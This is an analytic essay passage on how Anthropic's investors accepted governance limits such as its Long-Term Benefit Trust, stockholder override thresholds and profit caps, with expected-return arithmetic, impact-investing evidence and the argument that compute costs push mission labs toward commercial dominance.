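Spark Capital, a venture firm, led Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023, and Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures joined it. According to Fortune (2023), the round valued Anthropic at nearly $5 billion, and Google had already paid $300 million for an estimated 10 per cent of the company at the end of 2022. Google, Salesforce and Zoom were strategic investors. Salesforce and Zoom had products that could use Anthropic's models, and Google had computing power to sell to Anthropic.

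By now Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, and the company told investors and the public that it would use the money to expand its products, support businesses using them, and do safety research. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined the board. She praised the mission "to build reliable and honest AI systems", then cited the "overwhelmingly positive response" to the company's products. This resembles the mission-pays view, in which customers reward a lab for being trustworthy. But she said this in a press release on the day her firm's investment became public, when almost any investor would have said something similar.

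Anthropic also said that it had spent the past year refining its governance, thanked its investors for their support in "developing different approaches to corporate governance", and promised details within months. Investors could see those details sooner, in the charter that Anthropic amended when Series C closed. The amended charter created the trust's special shares and a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill, and it would eventually put investors' directors in a minority.

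### How the trust worked

The public got its explanation of the trust from Anthropic in September 2023 and from the company's outside lawyers the following month.

Only the trust can own its special shares, called Class T common stock. Morley and colleagues describe the shares' financial claim as "very small".

The trustees' power to elect and remove directors grows in stages, from one of the five seats to two and then three, depending on how much time has passed and how much money Anthropic has raised. According to the charter, which Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, 2024), the final step comes on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion, whichever is earlier. The fundraising condition brought the date forward to November 2024. The charter gives one of the two remaining seats to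 holders of preferred stock and the other to holders of voting common stock. Large investments therefore brought forward the date when investors and founders together would choose only a minority of the board.

The trustees were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the technology executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

Class T stock also comes with "protective provisions", which mostly give the trustees advance notice of major changes, not a veto. For example, Anthropic must give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the total votes. The trustees can use that time to object or to exercise their power over directors.

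After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees, none of whom could have a financial stake. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The other three led charities or global health organisations. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it may refuse on certain grounds, such as customer confidentiality or plainly unreasonable expense.

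Most trusts exist for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so the right to enforce its terms belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

An investor reading all this in 2023 could take some reassurance from Anthropic's statement that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "our ordinary commercial strategy". The trust was meant for extreme events, such as deciding whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. In most other matters, Anthropic considered public benefit and returns to stockholders "often strongly synergistic". An investor who accepted this could expect the trust to have very little effect on returns in ordinary years, though it might reduce them a great deal in a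 crisis.

### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman found the percentages in the charter. Three groups of stockholders can each approve the change in separate votes, or stockholders can approve it in one combined vote. Non-voting shares and the trust's own shares do not count.

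| Period | Separate votes, all three required | Or one combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of Series A shares, and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of all votes |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A shares, and 75% of other voting preferred shares | 85% of all votes |

Before the charter became available, the supermajority clause alarmed some outsiders. In an earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that a few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, might easily be able to assemble a supermajority. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid provoking stockholders who could abolish their powers. He objected that Anthropic advertised the trust as a check on profit while withholding the terms needed to judge it. He did not argue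 that the trust should have unlimited power.

A commenter on the post replied that "powerless" was the wrong word unless a simple majority could overrule the trustees, and that a limited power is still a power. Others brought up OpenAI, whose nonprofit board used its formal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days. The disagreement was about whether a right is worth much if its holder cannot successfully use it in a crisis, and knowing the percentages is not enough to settle that.

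They show whose agreement stockholders would need, and outside investors have less power than the criticism suggested. Separate votes need the founders' agreement, and the founders can block a combined vote if they hold more than 25 per cent of the votes, or more than 15 per cent from November 2025. It is not clear how many votes the founders held in 2023, but Google and Amazon, the investors Stein-Perlman worried about, held none.

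In the separate votes, Series A shares count as their own group, so their holders could block a change that the founders and every later investor wanted, even though the Series A round was by far the smallest of the three. This may have been a deliberate choice to let the most safety-minded investors protect the trust, but Anthropic has not said so. The Series A investors could still be outvoted in the combined vote. Suppose the founders held 40 per cent of all votes, employees 15, Series A investors 10 and other investors 35. If everyone except the Series A investors wanted to abolish the trust, they would lose the separate votes but could still abolish it by winning the combined vote with 90 per cent.

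According to Stein-Perlman, changing the trust's powers in the charter also requires the approval of 75 per cent of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust has elected three directors, at least two of them would have to support weakening it, and the trustees can remove directors they elected. This makes the trust much harder to undo through the charter than the phrase "supermajority of stockholders" implies.

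After looking further, Stein-Perlman tentatively found the thresholds "super reasonable". He had also worried that stockholders could use their right to enforce the trust to take it over, but someone outside Anthropic told him that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. He had not confirmed this. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, a separate document that might contain other ways of changing the trustees' powers. He was also concerned that Matheny and Christiano, the two trustees with the most expertise in AI safety, had left by April 2024 and that the trust had not yet replaced them.

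A later change gave investors another kind of protection. By March 2025 the charter allowed a separate investors' rights agreement to require that certain board decisions have the support of either the investors' own director or at least 61 per cent of the board, which means four directors on a five-member board. The trust's three directors could not make those decisions without at least one other director. The agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether those decisions include dismissing the chief executive.

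The trust's designers defended the supermajority clause partly on the grounds that the design might be wrong. Anthropic called the trust "an experiment" and said that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, so the clause was for cases where the design turned out to be bad and the trustees would not agree to fix it. The thresholds rise over time because the company should have less left to learn and the stakes should be higher. Morley and colleagues add that the clause is a failsafe against what the trustees might do and that it "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

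These reasons are respectable, but they would justify different clauses. A clause meant only to correct mistakes could have required an independent judgment that the trust was failing in its purpose. Anthropic's clause has no such test, so stockholders with enough votes could abolish a trust that was doing what its designers intended. That made the trust more acceptable to investors. Fortune called the clause a "kill switch" in its 2026 article on Fried and Reiter's paper. In the paper, the two scholars judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but did not think it had solved the tension between mission and investors.

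Weiss cautions that outside guardians may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's founders, but they know less about its technology and may miss a danger they would have acted on. Trustees who meet from time to time and depend on the company for information face this problem even if nobody threatens their powers, and no voting threshold can remove it.

The thresholds described here predate the share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets those classes as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

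### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Some early investors seem to have believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, meaning that it would not release models more powerful than any its competitors had already released. This further limit does not appear in the charter or in Anthropic's account of the trust.

The most important witness is Moskovitz, who invested in Series A. After talking to Dario Amodei, he came away believing this was an explicit policy. He said so in a post that has since disappeared, but people who read it have described what he said. According to an essay critical of Anthropic, Singh, the FTX executive who invested in Series B, had the same impression, but this is second-hand.

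The fullest account comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who wasn't an investor but recalls discussing the company's plans at length with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood them, Anthropic would invest heavily in building large models, including some at or beyond the frontier, and use these for safety research. It would release only "second-best models" to the public, waiting for a competitor to release something better before it caught up. This would keep Anthropic relevant without intensifying the race. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted the policy, since Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

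Three matching accounts are better evidence than one, but they are not fully independent. Gwern described his conversation with Amodei after Moskovitz's version had become known, which may have influenced his memory, and he said he shared the impression everyone else seemed to have. The conversation also took place after Series B, so it cannot show what anyone heard before investing in the first two rounds. None of the three accounts cites a written promise.

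Anthropic's published statements support a weaker version of this claim. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It said it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". The statement describes a real delay when an early release might have been lucrative, but it does not commit Anthropic to delay again.

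Someone later raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some of them, not speaking for the company, answered that there had never been an explicit commitment. They said it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier, more like its "de facto strategic priorities at the time". Another person, commenting on Stein-Perlman's earlier post, said that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly told him they could not clarify its commitments and had referred him to its official publications.

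In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. If the restraint had been a policy, Anthropic had ended it without announcing the change.

Amodei may have sincerely described his plan at the time to people who heard it as a promise, or he may have known they would hear it that way and found the misunderstanding useful. The evidence fits both explanations, and without a record of what he said, there is no good way to choose between them. The choice matters less for what investors expected, because either way Moskovitz appears to have believed that the limit existed.

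An investor with that belief would have had reason to expect a modest commercial result. Customers who want the most capable model will buy it from a competitor, and a lab that always waits for its competitors misses the period when it could charge the most. It might still do well by being more reliable or following closely behind. But it would be odd for the same investor to confidently forecast that Anthropic would dominate its industry.

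### What the 2023 pitch deck promised

By the spring of 2023 Anthropic was making that kind of forecast to other investors. TechCrunch obtained its Series C pitch deck (slides for potential investors), and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises TechCrunch's report. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It was seeking $300 million immediately, at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had already secured half of the $300 million from a confidential investor.

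The money would pay for a model tentatively called Claude-next, ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. Training would take about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on tens of thousands of chips. Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had a peak speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the same training would have taken it about 105 days running continuously at that rate.

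Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also said that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck describes Claude-next as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", which may explain why Anthropic expected a lead to grow. If each generation of models helps to train the next, a company that starts ahead improves faster.

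VentureBeat wrote that the plans might "come as a shock" to anyone who still thought of Anthropic mainly as a safety and research company. Anthropic's pitch had changed a lot since 2021, when it asked investors to pay for research. It was now telling them that a few companies would win almost everything and that it intended to be one of them.

Taken literally, the deck does not contradict the policy Gwern described. He thought Anthropic would train models at the frontier and hold back the best ones, and the deck's claim is about who trains the best models, not who releases them. But the combination makes little commercial sense, because Anthropic would have needed customers in a dozen industries to justify billions of dollars of investment, and would have been offering them a weaker product than it had. An investor who heard both messages would have had to conclude that the restraint was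 temporary or that the forecast was a sales pitch. There is no evidence that any investor heard both. The people who reported the promise of restraint had invested in earlier rounds or not at all, while Anthropic wrote the deck for Series C.

A pitch deck shows what a company wants investors to believe, and investors discount such claims heavily. The Series C price suggests they did so here. Suppose that a lab nobody could catch would be worth $400 billion, and that a lab which fell behind would be worth nothing. If we ignore later dilution and the wait for returns, a valuation of $4.1 billion implies about a 1 per cent chance of the first outcome. The $400 billion is only an illustration, but any figure large enough to match the deck's language gives a small probability. The Series C investors may have hoped for the outcome Anthropic described, but they did not have to assume it to justify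 the price.

The deck's timetable also made the trust more important than it looked. Anthropic told investors that the models of 2025 and 2026 would determine which company won. Under the charter it adopted when the round closed, the trustees would be able to elect a majority of the board by May 2027. If the forecast was right, people with no financial stake in Anthropic would gain control of its board around the time competitors could no longer catch up with it.

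## Why would an investor accept these limits?

The people who funded OpenAI and Anthropic could have put the same money into startups that offered full voting rights and no cap on returns. Investors have given, or acted on, five reasons for accepting less: safety attracts customers, a mission attracts scarce researchers, funding from safety-minded investors keeps out investors who don't care about safety, the potential payoff is enormous, and some investors profit in ways the limits don't cover. An investor could hold several of these at once, but they require very different beliefs about the future.

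### Safety wins customers

Mathews (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that an investor remembers Amodei describing the risks of AI over dinner in 2023, while he was raising Anthropic's $750 million Series D. The investor said they believed that large language models would never succeed if they weren't trustworthy. This is the simplest form of the view that the mission is good for business. But the investor joined after the early rounds and was speaking anonymously almost three years later, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had made its principles front-page news.

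Venture firms have made the same case in writing. Lightspeed's *Deepening Our Partnership With Anthropic* (2025) called safety and reliability Anthropic's "ultimate competitive advantage". It predicted that AI would have a "WannaCry moment", a reference to the 2017 ransomware attack that made companies take cybersecurity seriously, and that the world would then demand what Anthropic had been building. Menlo Ventures wrote that Anthropic's safety methods let businesses trust its models. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Anthropic Series E* stressed systems "that enterprises can trust".

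All three firms published these notes after Anthropic's sales had risen sharply, and they were promoting a company they partly owned. They also gave other reasons for its success. Lightspeed called the revenue growth "a direct result of scaling intelligence", meaning more capable models. Menlo said customers chose Anthropic for its technical leadership, and Bessemer was most excited by the speed of its growth. The WannaCry prediction counts slightly against the claim that safety was already selling, because if customers will demand safety only after a disaster, they are not yet paying full price for it.

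"Trust" can mean that a model serves its customers reliably or that it doesn't harm other people, and customers have more reason to pay for the first. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions, admits what it doesn't know and keeps data private, because the bank suffers if the model fails. Amodei had this in mind when he told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and spoke of "synergies" between safety work and sales. Some of Anthropic's research serves both purposes. In its Series C announcement, Anthropic described alignment techniques that also helped models follow precise instructions and cope with hostile users. But if a model helps a stranger build a weapon, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers. The bank has little reason to pay extra to prevent that, and this is the kind of harm that worried Anthropic's founders most.

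Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so caution did not stop it from selling. But sales figures can't show whether caution attracted customers. Much of the demand was for a coding tool, and programmers might have bought an equally capable one from a less careful company.

In at least one case, Anthropic's caution set it back badly. The journalist Rajiv Singh recounts in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company's founders delayed Claude's release because they feared starting a race, which OpenAI then started with ChatGPT. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that by the time Anthropic was raising its Series C, most traditional venture firms were afraid of spending billions on an apparent also-ran. Anthropic recovered, and before its stock-market listing in November 2026 its founders told investors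 that they would make the same choice again. Because this was a statement of principle, investors who heard it could not assume that every cautious decision would benefit the company financially.

If safety were always profitable, a board that cared only about profit would choose it anyway, and nobody would need a trust or a nonprofit parent. Investors who accept the limits because they expect safety to be profitable have not necessarily agreed to accept lower returns when safety and profit conflict.

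### The mission attracts scarce researchers

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and a lab without them has little to sell. If those people will only work for a lab with a credible mission, investors have to accept the limits for the lab to hire them.

Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital came close to this argument in 2023. In a statement reproduced in Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C*, she praised Anthropic's "world-class technical team" and its dedication to making AI both safe and capable. Three years later she told Forbes that the investment was "a big leap of faith, but this was the team that built GPT ...", the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. The later remark is about the team's record, and she did not say in either that the mission had brought the team together.

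An investor who wanted to back Anthropic's founders had to accept the structure they preferred. The founders had left OpenAI, a well-funded lab, partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products. Their departure is evidence that the structure helped attract the founding team, but it doesn't establish that the same structure would attract the next thousand employees.

Weiss argues that limits can drive talent away. Startups usually pay less than large companies and make up the difference with shares that might become very valuable. If a cap applies to employees as well as investors, as OpenAI's did, a researcher may prefer uncapped shares elsewhere or demand a higher salary. Anthropic's trust did not cap the value of employees' shares, so recruits could have both the mission and the chance of a fortune. That combination makes Anthropic attractive to work for, but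 it is hard to tell whether people came for the mission or the money. Tallinn has said it is plausible that having safety-minded investors helped Anthropic's early recruiting, but that this is unclear to him.

A better test would be whether researchers turned down more money elsewhere to join, or left when they thought the company was abandoning its purpose. Staff who came for the mission also have informal control, because they can take their skills to a competitor. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Losing those allies would be a commercial problem as well as a moral one for an investor who had valued the mission as a recruiting tool. But by then Anthropic's shares had made many of its staff rich, which gave them a strong reason to stay whatever they thought of the company's direction.

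### Safety-minded money displaces other money

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A, saw AI as a threat and invested in companies building it in the hope of making them safer. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he says, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." For an investor with this aim, governance limits are part of the reason to invest.

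The argument depends on what would have happened without the investor. Suppose that safety-minded investors put $100 million into a lab that could otherwise have raised $70 million from investors with no interest in safety. Of that, $70 million replaces the other investors' money and gives the safety-minded ones shares, and perhaps influence, that the others would have had. The remaining $30 million is additional funding, which makes the lab bigger and speeds up the technology they fear.

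Tallinn saw this danger when he invested. He told Semafor that it was great to have a safety-focused lab but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone move faster. He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

By the spring of 2023, Tallinn thought the strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing its work. He now wanted governments to limit the computing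 power that companies could use to train new models.

Critics have asked why Tallinn would fund AI when he is so worried about it. He has answered that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture funds would have backed Anthropic from the start if he hadn't, perhaps at a better price for the company. His impression was that the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. Daniela Amodei remembers a harder market, and told Forbes that in 2021 AI was not a "supersexy, exciting thing that you would want to invest in". Both are recalling events years later, and both accounts suit the person giving them, because Tallinn's relieves him of responsibility for creating a dangerous competitor and Amodei's makes the company's rise more impressive.

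Tallinn can't claim the full benefit of both his own account and Amodei's. If his own is right, his money did little to speed up AI, but he can't take much credit for Anthropic's existence. If Amodei's is right, Tallinn helped create a safety-conscious lab but displaced very little of other investors' money.

Even if others would have funded the lab, who owns the shares may matter. Series A holders vote as a separate group on some changes to Anthropic's trust, so replacing an indifferent investor with a concerned one could help protect the trust. But the displaced investor still has the money and may put it into a lab with no such trust. Investing also lends a lab the investor's reputation. Tallinn has acknowledged that appearing to approve of Anthropic made him hesitate.

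Another of Tallinn's justifications is that he would spend the profits on AI safety. That requires the investment to succeed in time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he concedes that the plan works badly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell his. He had perhaps the best reason of any backer to want both strict limits and a large return.

### The possible win is enormous

Venture firms usually justify a risky investment by its best possible outcome. Spark Capital, in a presentation for a public pension investor in Nebraska, described its approach as "3x to 5x underwriting with uncapped upside". It buys when it expects to make three to five times its money, and it hopes that a few companies will do far better. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo, discussed why his firm broke its own investing rules for Anthropic, and why the size of a stake matters less in an "outlier-driven"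 market, in 20VC's *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round* (2026). (Tallinn had in fact led the first round two years before Menlo invested.)

It is tempting to conclude that when the prize is this big the limits hardly matter. A simple calculation shows that for a profit cap this is often wrong. Suppose an investor thinks a lab has a 90 per cent chance of returning nothing, a 9 per cent chance of returning ten times the investment and a 1 per cent chance of returning a thousand times. The expected return, as a multiple of the investment, is

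0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9.

A cap of a hundred times changes only the last term:

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9.

The cap removes 83 per cent of the investment's expected value, even though it has only a 1 per cent chance of applying. The size of this loss depends almost entirely on how likely the investor thinks a thousandfold return is. The table keeps the chance of a tenfold return at 9 per cent and varies the chance of a thousandfold one.

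| Chance of a 1,000-fold return | Expected return without a cap | Expected return with a 100-fold cap | Value lost to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 1% | 10.9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 5% | 50.9 | 5.9 | 88% |

An investor who thinks a thousandfold return is impossible loses nothing to the cap, but with these odds would expect to lose money and should invest only for the sake of the mission. An investor who puts the chance at 1 per cent gives up most of the expected value, but still expects to almost double their money. A very large potential return can therefore make a capped investment worthwhile, although the cap also removes more of that return as it grows.

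Accepting a cap therefore shows only that the investor preferred the capped deal to the alternatives. It doesn't prove that the investor thought an extreme outcome impossible or was willing to sacrifice money for the mission. They may have thought the capped return was still worth the risk.

Nor does it reveal whether they expected the cap to last. Take the investor with the 1 per cent estimate, and suppose they will only invest if they expect to triple their money. The capped deal offers 1.9 times, so they should refuse it if they are certain that the cap will hold. If they think there is a probability *q* that the lab will later remove the cap, the expected return is

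1.9 + 9*q*,

which reaches 3 when *q* is about 12 per cent. A modest suspicion that the lab will give way is enough to turn a refusal into an acceptance. From the outside, this investor looks exactly like one who is satisfied with 1.9 times or who is giving up money for the public good. Only private forecasts or later conduct could tell them apart.

In the same example, a trust costs an investor much less than a cap. Suppose that in the thousandfold case there is a 10 per cent chance that the trustees make a decision that halves the return. This lowers the expected return from 10.9 to 10.4, a loss of under 5 per cent. The odds are invented, but they help explain why a venture fund that had promised its own investors uncapped upside could accept Anthropic's trust more easily than OpenAI's cap.

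Weiss objects to profit caps for a related reason. A cap far above the likely payout doesn't change an investor's behaviour, and a cap near it can turn the investor against even a profitable safety feature, as in his $50 million example. Only a cap far below the likely payout makes the investor indifferent to the company's value, so that even a little public spirit is enough for the investor to support the feature. But a venture fund has little reason to accept a cap that low, so the caps that investors readily sign are mostly ones that don't affect how they behave.

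Anthropic's history shows that extreme returns were at least possible. Its market value was $1.6 trillion a week after its November 2026 listing, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). That is about 320 times the Series C valuation of nearly $5 billion. A hundredfold cap in that round would have limited investors' returns unless later share issues had diluted their stakes by more than 69 per cent. Forbes reported that even at Anthropic's earlier valuation of $380 billion, Spark's stake was worth at least twice the $1.4 billion fund that the firm used for its first investment in Anthropic. According to *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*, in The Information, at least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their money.

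None of this shows what odds of success the investors saw in 2023. Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her partners to make what was then Spark's largest investment. Those memos would be much better evidence than the result, but they are not public. She had to argue the case at length, which suggests that the firm did not consider success certain.

Later accounts can also make a bet sound bolder than it was. Menlo Ventures wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was "pre-product, pre-revenue" when it first invested in 2023. Menlo took part in Anthropic's Series C, according to Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that represented Spark. By then, Anthropic was already offering Claude to businesses. When Menlo led the next round late that year, the deal valued Anthropic at $15 billion or more, at least 75 times annualised revenue, according to Efrati's *VCs Are Acting Strangely in OpenAI and Anthropic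 Deals*. Those figures imply revenue of about $200 million a year. Menlo was still taking a large risk, but more on the price and the competition than on whether there would ever be a product.

### Some investors earn their return elsewhere

Efrati was puzzled that venture firms bought shares in AI labs at inflated prices, but he found it easy to understand why Google, Microsoft or the chipmaker Nvidia would. Strategic investors like these can profit from a lab without profiting from its shares.

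A cap on the returns from an investor's shares doesn't limit what it earns by selling to the lab. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, which spends $800 million of it renting the cloud company's computers. If the cloud company keeps 30 per cent of that after costs, it has earned $240 million before anyone knows whether the lab will succeed. It keeps that money even if the lab fails and the shares become worthless. If the lab thrives and spends $10 billion a year on the computers, the same margin brings in $3 billion a year.

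Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, reasoned this way in her 2019 email about OpenAI's cap. The email is the strongest evidence for any of the five reasons, because she wrote it to colleagues before the deal closed and had no need to impress the public.

Access to technology and people can also be worth more than a dividend. Weiss points to three struggling AI startups that made unusual deals with large technology companies: Adept with Amazon, Character.AI with Google, and Inflection with Microsoft. In deals of this kind, the large company hires the startup's staff and licenses its technology, and the startup uses the licence fee to repay its investors. These deals suggest that a large technology company may want a startup's staff and technology even when it has little interest in owning the business.

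Weiss concludes that a cap can restrain only investors who care mainly about profit and earn it mainly through their shares. Much of the money in AI comes from other kinds of investors. He cites PitchBook data showing that deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 per cent of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Those deals also included money from other investors, such as venture funds, so the corporations' own share was smaller.

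Suppliers continued to invest in Anthropic as it grew. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026, Fortune reported. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of its shares that November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A supplier can lose money on the shares and still gain from the business relationship.

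Cloud revenue explains why Microsoft, Google and Amazon could accept limits that would trouble an ordinary investor. It doesn't explain why Spark, Menlo or Khosla Ventures accepted them, since those firms had no cloud service to sell. It is also the least reassuring reason for anyone who hoped the limits would change investors' behaviour, because a cloud company with capped shares still gains whenever the lab trains larger models or releases them sooner.

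### How unusual were these investors?

Many investors give up some return for a social purpose, though usually not much. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) examined about 24,000 investments that about 3,500 investors made in venture and growth funds between 1995 and 2014. Of the 4,659 funds, 159 were impact funds, which openly pursued a social or environmental goal alongside profit. Adjusted for industry, region and age, the impact funds' annual returns were 4.7 percentage points lower than the other funds'.

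Low returns alone do not prove that investors knowingly gave up money, since they might have expected to do better. So Barber and colleagues used information available when each fund was raising money to estimate its expected return, and then looked at which funds investors chose. If investors are as likely to pick an impact fund as an ordinary fund with a forecast return three percentage points a year higher, they are in effect giving up those three points for the impact. On average, they accepted forecast returns 2.5 to 3.7 points lower for impact funds.

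Willingness to give up returns varied by type of investor. Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds gave up relatively large amounts, and foundations gave up a little in some versions of the analysis. Investors subject to laws that restrict investing for non-financial reasons gave up less. Hoffman's foundation and the Center for Emerging Risk Research are more like the mission-driven investors in the study than like a typical venture firm, which manages other people's money and needs their agreement, or at least their patience, to sacrifice returns.

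These amounts are small compared with what a profit cap could cost. If the investment in the earlier example paid out after ten years, an expected 10.9 times the money without the cap would correspond to growth of 27 per cent a year, and 1.9 times with it to 6.6 per cent. Someone who believed those odds and accepted the cap for the sake of the mission would give up about 20 percentage points a year, more than five times what investors in the study typically gave up. The comparison is rough, because the growth rate of an expected return is not the same as an expected annual return. Still, it suggests that most investors who accepted OpenAI's cap either thought an extreme outcome very unlikely or had some reason besides generosity.

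Barber and colleagues also found tentative signs that investors pay most for goals such as reducing poverty or protecting the environment, and little or nothing for goals such as health and education infrastructure. The researchers suggest that people sacrifice more for a public good than for something that could be profitable on its own. If that is true of AI, telling investors that safety is profitable could make them less willing to pay for it.

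Evidence on public benefit corporations (PBCs) is thinner. Weiss cites a study by Michael Dorff and colleagues, who counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. Venture firms made about 50,000 investments in the same period, roughly 70 for every one in a PBC. Most of the 707 came from venture firms and other typical startup investors, so at least some of them accept the form. But the count doesn't show whether PBCs are rare because investors dislike them or because few founders choose them. It also doesn't show whether investors would accept caps or independent trusts, which restrict them much more.

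Weiss thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could impose such terms because of who their founders were. Investors will overlook very unusual conditions for the chance to back a star founder, while an ordinary startup that tried the same thing would lose them to a simpler deal. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic's Series A was about 11 times the median for its stage, its Series B 25 times and its Series C 18 times.

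These figures support him less than they seem to. People who shared the founders' concerns led the first two rounds, so the size of those rounds does not show that ordinary investors were giving in to a star's demands. The Series C is a better test, because Spark, a conventional venture firm, led it and accepted the trust. But if Forbes is right that most venture firms stayed away, Anthropic had few eager investors to choose from at the time. Spark may have accepted the trust because it expected to lose little by it.

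Weiss is more persuasive on how bargaining power changes. A founder's reputation matters most when a few admirers can supply the money a lab needs. Weiss notes that as OpenAI's need for capital grew beyond anything Silicon Valley had seen, its investors gained leverage and reportedly pressed harder for changes to its structure.

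## Does the cost of compute push a mission lab toward commercial dominance?

OpenAI needed that capital mainly to pay for compute. A common argument holds that the same need will push any mission-driven lab toward commercial dominance, whatever its founders and early backers wanted. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Research on the most capable models needs a great deal of compute.
2. Donations can't pay for it, so the lab needs outside capital.
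3. Investors provide that capital in stages.
4. At each stage they want evidence that the business is growing.
5. Competitors keep raising the amount of compute a lab needs to keep up.
6. So the lab must aim to lead the market.

If this argument is right, a backer who understood it in 2019 or 2021 had good reason to expect the limits not to last. But steps 1 to 5 could all be true and the conclusion still false. They imply that a lab must raise a lot of money repeatedly and grow fast enough to keep raising it, but not that it must beat everyone else. Airlines also need billions of dollars for equipment, and most survive without dominating their industry.

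The cost of compute pushes a mission lab toward commercial dominance only if investors will fund only the leader or the runner-up earns too little to pay its bills. In 2023, Anthropic told investors something similar, that the leading labs of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch. That is a claim about how the AI market works, and it doesn't follow from the cost of compute.

Working at the technical frontier is also different from dominating the market. A lab might train some of the best models in the world, use them mostly for research, and sell little. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes that the company's safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology", which it could lose by failing to find enough compute or by botching a major training run. This would be a reason to buy chips even for a lab with no investors and no wish to dominate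 the market.

### The funding emails of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI's founders worked through most of the argument before they had any equity investors. In December 2024, OpenAI published many of their emails, which it selected to support its case that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. But the emails were written at the time, and they show how quickly the founders changed their minds about compute.

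In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that huge clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By 12 June 2017 he was writing that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments but had not made any single experiment much faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips, so it could be a hundred times bigger without taking longer. The smallest cluster that could compete had therefore grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

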